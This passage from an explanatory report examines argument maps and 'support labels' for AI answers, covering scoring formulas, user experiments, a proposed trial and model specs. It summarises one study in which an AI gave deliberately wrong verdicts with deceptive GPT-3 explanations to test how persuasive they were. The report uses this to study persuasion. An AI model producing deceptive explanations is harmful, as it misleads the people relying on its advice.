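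The maps in the experiment also differ from support labels. Their links show only support and objection, so an arithmetic division and a survey would be linked to their conclusions in the same way. The instructions to GPT-5.4 give each premise its own link, so readers can't tell whether two premises support the conclusion only when combined or are separate arguments. The verbal puzzles all require deduction from facts given in the question, so the results don't show whether a map would help someone judge an unrepresentative survey or a poor analogy. The maps also used shorter wording than the text, so part of their effect may have come from brevity.

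### Calculating a verdict from the map

A program can also use a map to reach its answer. In the system that Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. A fixed formula then calculates a score for the claim:

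1. Combine the supporting arguments. Two with scores *a* and *b* give a total support of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
2. Combine the opposing arguments in the same way.
3. Subtract the smaller total from the larger. If support is larger, move the claim's starting score that fraction of the way towards 1. If opposition is larger, move it that fraction of the way towards 0.

Suppose the claim that the pump will be cheaper to run starts at 0.5. The survey supports it with a score of 0.8, the neighbour's experience supports it with 0.5, and the small old radiators oppose it with 0.6. Total support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the opposition, so the claim's score is

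0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

The system treats a claim as true if its score is above 0.5. If the household learns about the underfloor heating next door and sets the neighbour's argument to 0, the claim's score falls to 0.6. If the household also raises the argument about the radiators to 0.9, opposition exceeds support by 0.1, so the claim's score falls to 0.45 and the verdict changes to false.

Freedman and colleagues prove that raising a supporting argument's score can never lower the claim's score, and that raising an opposing argument's score can never increase it. An edit therefore has a predictable effect, unlike an objection typed into an ordinary chat. In one of their examples, the system wrongly classified a claim as false, and lowering the score of a fallacious objection from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. A mistaken edit would affect the claim's score just as predictably.

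In this last step, the stated support is also the causal route to the verdict, because the software calculates the verdict from the map. A chain of thought cannot guarantee this. However, the formula does not show where the scores came from. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the system scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. If the claim had started at 0.5, those two arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. It must have started at about 0.71, so most of the final score came from a starting score for which the map contains no reason.

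The starting score also affects accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 85 per cent of medical claims when it just answered true or false. With one argument on each side and a starting score chosen by the model, the system was right about 83 per cent. When every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments decided the verdict, accuracy fell to 74 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might write or score arguments better.

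The formula also treats every supporting argument as separate. If ten retailers repeated the maker's brochure and each scored 0.3, their total support would be 0.97, even though the brochure was their only source. Two premises that scored 0.8 each would total 0.96 even if the conclusion needed both, when the total should be below 0.8. The scores are not strictly probabilities, but users who see percentages will probably read them that way. A builder should therefore merge premises that need each other, and sources that copy each other, into single arguments before calculating anything.

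### Maps in an ordinary chat

The system in Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, brings maps into open-ended conversation. It displays a map beside each answer and can draw four types:

| Type of map | Contents | Calculates a score |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Logical formulas joined by named inference rules | No |
| Toulmin | Claim, grounds, warrant, backing and rebuttal | No |
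| Quantitative | Arguments for and against, each with a confidence score | Yes |
| Bayesian | Starting probabilities and the conclusions derived from them | Yes |

Propositional maps come closest to having support labels on their links, which use rules such as modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". But the rules of propositional logic are all deductive, so they can't be used to label the step from a survey to a forecast or from one house to another. In automatic mode, the system also chooses at most one type of map for each question, but the heat-pump answer mixes a calculation, a survey, a comparison and a manufacturer's claim.

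Other language models check each map before the user sees it. At the medium setting, three judges vote on whether it is valid, complete and readable, among other criteria. If most of them reject it, the model that drew it can repair it up to twice. The user then sees the map even if it still fails. In the researchers' demonstration, someone asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. Two judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments are not connected to the claim.

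Users can edit the quantitative and Bayesian maps. In the demonstration, the case for accepting the request stands at 40 per cent in the repaired map. When the user raises the confidence that they have enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, the formula raises that figure to 52 per cent. The user then submits the edit with a note, and the model draws a new map without one of its earlier objections, which raises the figure to 63 per cent. The model has instructions to accept an edit or justify keeping its own map, but the demonstration can't show whether it would reject a mistaken edit.

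Nowak and colleagues also checked whether drawing maps makes answers less accurate, comparing them with ordinary chain-of-thought answers. They turned the judges off for this test. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and benchmark | No map | Four map types | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 86.5 to 91.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.2 | 16.2 to 20.6 | 18.3 |
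| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 79.5 to 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 85.8 to 86.2 | 86.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 25.6 to 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 82.8 to 84.3 | 83.6 |

When the type of map was chosen automatically, accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary reasoning on every benchmark. The wrong type could lower accuracy more. For example, quantitative and Toulmin maps lowered DeepSeek's score on StrategyQA by about 5 points. These figures measure only the accuracy of the answers, and a correct answer can still come with a bad map. The researchers have not yet compared the judges' decisions with those of human raters, or tested whether the maps help people find planted errors.

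They also warn that a map "renders the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation". The link from the household's bills to the break-even figure would look the same whether the model had calculated 3.75 or remembered it.

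## Testing labels on users and deciding when to show them

Support labels are useful only if they help people make better decisions. Several experiments come close to testing this. They marked claims as supported, verified or false, or changed how an AI phrased its advice, but none marked the kind of inference behind a claim.

### Noticing evidence and bad logic

*Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, 2020) describes a device that listens to an argument and tells the wearer whether the speaker has given any evidence. According to the Hackster article *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, the device is a pair of audio glasses linked to a phone, which transcribes the speech and sends it to a program that classifies the argument. In an experiment, people used the device while judging spoken statements. When it explained its feedback, they found claims with evidence significantly more reasonable than claims without, and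 agreed with them more.

That is the first thing a label has to achieve, but it doesn't show whether people judged how good the evidence was. For example, "The pump lasts 20 years, because the brochure gives that figure" comes with evidence, but it is less reliable than "water boils at 100 degrees", which comes with none.

People may notice some bad arguments without any help. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate either news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each statement and could change their rating. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some people also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. These were the effects of wrong verdicts on belief in the headlines:

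| Wrong verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Difference if the explanation was logically invalid | −0.35 | −0.31 (not significant) |

An explanation was invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. For example, GPT-3 supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand by writing that Newsmax backed Donald Trump and had hired Trump's former campaign manager. Both could be true of a broadcaster with no such plans. For false headlines, invalid logic cost an explanation about as much persuasive force as explanations added on average. (One sentence in the paper reports an increase in belief, but the coefficient, the heading and the abstract all indicate a decrease.)

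The result for true headlines makes this less convincing. For these headlines the wrong verdict was "false", so people who saw through a bad argument should have believed the headline more. The estimate is in the opposite direction, although that could be chance. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and there were only 28 headlines. One trivia example in the materials is also wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and calls it deceptive to say that the box is bright orange, although that is its actual colour.

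If readers have some resistance to invalid arguments, a wrong label could weaken it, because seeing "deduction" beside an invalid step gives them a reason not to check it. Builders also can't assume that knowing the topic protects users. People who rated themselves as knowing more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

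### Following a mark that may be wrong

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people three short texts each, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate and others were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk that began with an emperor of the fictional "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel that listed sources and the number of verified claims, such as "5/5". They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

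| Mark | Accurate texts | Invented texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel produced a large gap in ratings, but the researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always right. Participants could have given these ratings by reading only the panel. Everyone who saw the panel beside an invented text saw the same text, about matcha, so the topic may explain part of the low rating.

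Zhang and colleagues tested the real scoring software separately, on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of them false. A true answer scored better than a false one about 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting well-matched sources did not help on its own, because many pages support popular misconceptions. A household that trusted the real score as much as these participants trusted the panel would be relying on a score that barely separates true answers from false ones.

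In *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants watched short video clips that made true and false claims, once with a smartwatch and once without. The watch buzzed after a false claim and displayed a brief correction, but the researchers deliberately made it wrong about one claim in eight and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. On a seven-point scale, average belief in the false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 with the watch and ended at 3.92 without it. Belief in true claims did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

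But when the watch buzzed at a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about 1 point, whereas belief in other true claims rose by about 1.5. A wrong buzz therefore made a difference of about 2.5 points, compared with less than 2 for a right one. Participants made twice as many checks with the watch as without it (10.5 against 5.3), but this count includes glances at the watch itself. They spent no more time overall, so they may not have done any extra checking of their own.

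These experiments are good evidence that people act on marks, including wrong ones. They are much weaker evidence that people would use a support label, because the panel and the buzz both signalled what to believe, while a support label leaves that judgement to the user. For example, "calculated from your bills" can be an accurate label for a wrong figure.

### Asking readers a question

The effect of a label such as "Based on one similar house: does yours have the same radiators?" also depends on how people respond to questions. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims and let them ask for advice on each one. The researchers wrote the advice by hand from Wikipedia evidence, phrasing it in eight ways. Overall, accuracy rose from 56.1 per cent before advice to 72.3 per cent after it.

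Advice that set out the reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 21.6 points, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this or a plain statement of the evidence helped most. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, but they still raised people's confidence, as every phrasing did. People also took 18 seconds longer over claims with questions than over claims with plain evidence. Many participants disliked the questions, and one asked for advice with "no questions after".

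This seems to count against labels that name a check, but the questions in the experiment often asked for something the reader didn't know. For the claim that Phil Knight created the shoe company ASICS, the advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which doesn't help someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike. By contrast, a household can find out what radiators it has. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which an AI that asked questions improved people's judgement of logic more than one that gave ordinary explanations.

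Sabouri and colleagues call their work exploratory. Each phrasing was tested on only five claims, none of which appeared with another phrasing, so some claims may have been easier to correct. The ratings still give reason not to choose labels by popularity. The phrasing people liked most added tangential details to the evidence, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Satisfaction was an equally poor guide in the *Graphionale* experiment with argument maps.

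### A trial of support labels

A direct test would randomly assign people to five groups, all reading the same advice:

| Group | What appears beside "this pump will probably beat 3.75" |
|---|---|
| No labels | Nothing |
| Correct labels | "From a survey of other houses" |
| Random labels | A label that belongs to some other claim, such as "calculated" |
| Confidence only | "80 per cent" |
| Sources only | A link to the survey |

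Each person would decide whether to follow the assistant's advice in 20 cases, such as whether to replace a boiler. Everyone would have the same folder of bills, surveys and brochures, and the researchers would write each case so that a careful reader of the folder could tell which choice was better. The wrong answers would contain the typical faults of each kind of support: a mistyped price, a survey of very different houses, a neighbour with underfloor heating, or a maker that had tested its pumps for only a few months. The correct labels would accurately describe the stated support in both right and wrong answers, so the labels alone would not reveal the errors, unlike the panel of verified claims.

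The test includes random labels because a label may persuade people merely by looking rigorous, just as explanations with very little content can. If people accept more advice with correct labels than with none, they may have used the labels to judge the claims, or they may have taken the labels as a sign of careful work. Random labels look the same but carry no information about the claims, so comparing the group shown correct labels with the group shown random ones shows what the information adds.

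To make the random labels, the researchers could shuffle the correct labels among the claims, which keeps each label as common as before. If the four kinds of support appear equally often, about a quarter of the shuffled labels will be right by chance. Others will be absurd, such as "calculated" beside a story about a neighbour, and may make people distrust the whole answer. Correct labels would then look better than random ones even if they did no good. The researchers should therefore compare the groups that saw correct and random labels with the group that saw none, and ask people afterwards whether any labels seemed wrong.

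| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only correct labels help people tell right advice from wrong | People use the information in the labels |
| Both kinds of label make people accept more of everything | Labels look rigorous |
| Both kinds make people accept less of everything | Labels work as a general warning |
| Correct labels do no better than a percentage or a link | The simpler display is enough |

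The researchers should record which documents people opened and ask them what was wrong with any advice they rejected. If the label "from one similar house" works as intended, people who see it should more often open the description of the neighbour's house and name the underfloor heating as the problem. Someone who rejects the advice but can't say why may only have become more suspicious.

Realistic error rates would make the trial expensive. Suppose that people with no labels accept 60 per cent of the wrong advice and that correct labels reduce this to 50 per cent. If each person judged a single piece of wrong advice, the trial would need about 385 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If each person judges *m* pieces, and one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 (an assumption), the number per group is about

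385 × (1 + 0.2 × (*m* − 1)) ÷ *m*.

If 10 of the 20 answers are wrong, the trial needs 108 people per group, or 540 in all. It needs 231 per group, or 1,155 in all, if only 2 are wrong, which is closer to the error rate users of a good assistant would see. A first trial could reasonably use the higher error rate, as long as a second trial repeats the comparison at the lower rate before anyone puts the labels in a product.

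That second trial should also use labels from the software that would assign them in practice, because of the gap between the hand-set panel and the real score. Another group could take a short lesson on how each kind of support fails. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Hruschka and Appel in which brief teaching about fallacies helped people identify them a week later.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

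Even if labels reduce overreliance, they may increase underreliance. Suppose they cut acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 40 per cent, but also cut acceptance of right answers from 90 to 80 per cent. A decision is correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the share of correct decisions is

- without labels: 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)
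- with labels: 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)

Labels therefore change the share by 0.2(1 − *p*) − 0.1*p*, or 0.2 − 0.3*p*. The change is positive only if *p* is below two thirds.

| Answers that are right | Correct decisions without labels | Correct decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 79.8% |

The same labels would produce a gain of 5 points in a trial where half the answers were wrong and a loss of 7 points in an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time. But in the quiz by Kim and colleagues, sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A label with that effect would help however accurate the assistant was.

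Counting decisions also treats both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as rejecting a right one, the labels in this example are worthwhile when

*c* > *p* ÷ (2(1 − *p*)).

*c* has to be more than 4.5 if the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 49.5 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. A household that wrongly buys a heat pump has spent money it can't easily get back, whereas one that wrongly waits can still buy a pump next year, so *c* could well be above 4.5. But high stakes don't always favour labels. If an assistant correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, doubting the advice could be fatal, while acting on a false alarm would usually do much less harm.

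### When to show labels

If labels are always on, users don't have to remember to ask for them. Participants in the smartwatch experiment said lack of time was their biggest obstacle to checking information, closely followed by forgetting to check. But most labels would then appear beside claims that nobody doubts. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to fact-checking labels led to "label fatigue". A household that has got used to skipping labels on prices and boiling points may also skip the label on a forecast.

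Users like having a choice. Several of the watch's wearers wanted to switch it on and off, and one called it potentially distracting. People in the phrasing experiment asked for advice on 77 per cent of claims, but they had signed up to judge claims and learned straight away whether their judgements were right. In Kim and colleagues' quiz, people seldom opened the sources. Labels on request would mostly reach people who were already suspicious. Showing labels only on request works better for slow or lengthy checks. Zhang and colleagues' software needed an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too long for every turn of a conversation but tolerable when someone has asked for a closer look.

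An assistant could instead show labels only when the stakes are high. Many of the watch's wearers imagined using it in business meetings, political debates and sales pitches. "I don't trust salesmen," one explained. Another wouldn't use it in a hospital because they trusted doctors. These preferences seem to depend as much on whom the wearers distrust as on what they could lose, so the assistant would need its own rule for when to show labels. It could compare the harm of acting on wrong advice with the harm of rejecting right advice, though it would often have to guess at both.

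Labelling only the claim that decides the advice is simpler. To find it, software can reverse each claim in turn and check whether the recommendation changes. If the forecast is wrong and the pump won't beat 3.75, it won't be cheaper to run, so the recommendation changes. The recommendation stands even if the neighbour's bills never fell, because the survey still supports the forecast. The label should therefore go on the forecast.

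Readers might assume that someone has checked the unlabelled claims. It is mildly reassuring that when the watch failed to buzz at a false claim, wearers' belief in the claim hardly changed. But there were only 14 such cases, and some wearers worried that a missing warning would lead them to accept something false.

The last option is to state the support in the sentence itself, as in "The maker says the pump lasts 20 years" or "Most of the 500 pumps in the survey beat 3.75." Readers don't have to learn a set of labels, and the wording stays with the claim when someone copies it into an email. It also looks less like an official stamp. But people can easily skim past "the maker says", and models often drop such phrases when they summarise, as Kwon found with stored notes. The trial could include ordinary wording as a sixth group.

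Until someone runs that test, a cautious builder could use ordinary wording throughout and give the details on request. The builder would show a label only on the claim that decides the answer, and only when acting on wrong advice would be expensive or hard to undo. The label would come with a check the reader can carry out. Nobody has tested this combination either. Its main advantage is that most answers would have no label, which limits the effect if labels turn out to persuade readers by their appearance.

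### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Two of these values are relevant to support labels. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "honesty and transparency" covers truthfulness about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty, and "human agency" means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

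The first value means a model shouldn't write "I calculated this" beside a figure it remembered. The second is a reason to give the household something it can check. Both are compatible with always showing labels, showing them on request or using ordinary wording.

Earlier versions gave similar guidance. The October 2025 Spec listed ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including avoiding factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification could matter when a user offers a neighbour's experience as proof.

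Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". Honesty rules out a false label, but an assistant that gives the figure 3.75 without showing the division isn't being dishonest.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that AI agents deserve trust only if they show competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct, with technical systems to record where information came from. A label that names a way to check a claim would help with falsifiability by showing readers how they might prove the claim wrong. The paper's case rests on ethics and philosophy rather than tests on users.

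Whoever applies general values still has to make the difficult choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. For support labels, a hard case would be choosing between "this follows from your bills" and "I worked this out from your bills" for a figure that came from the model's memory.
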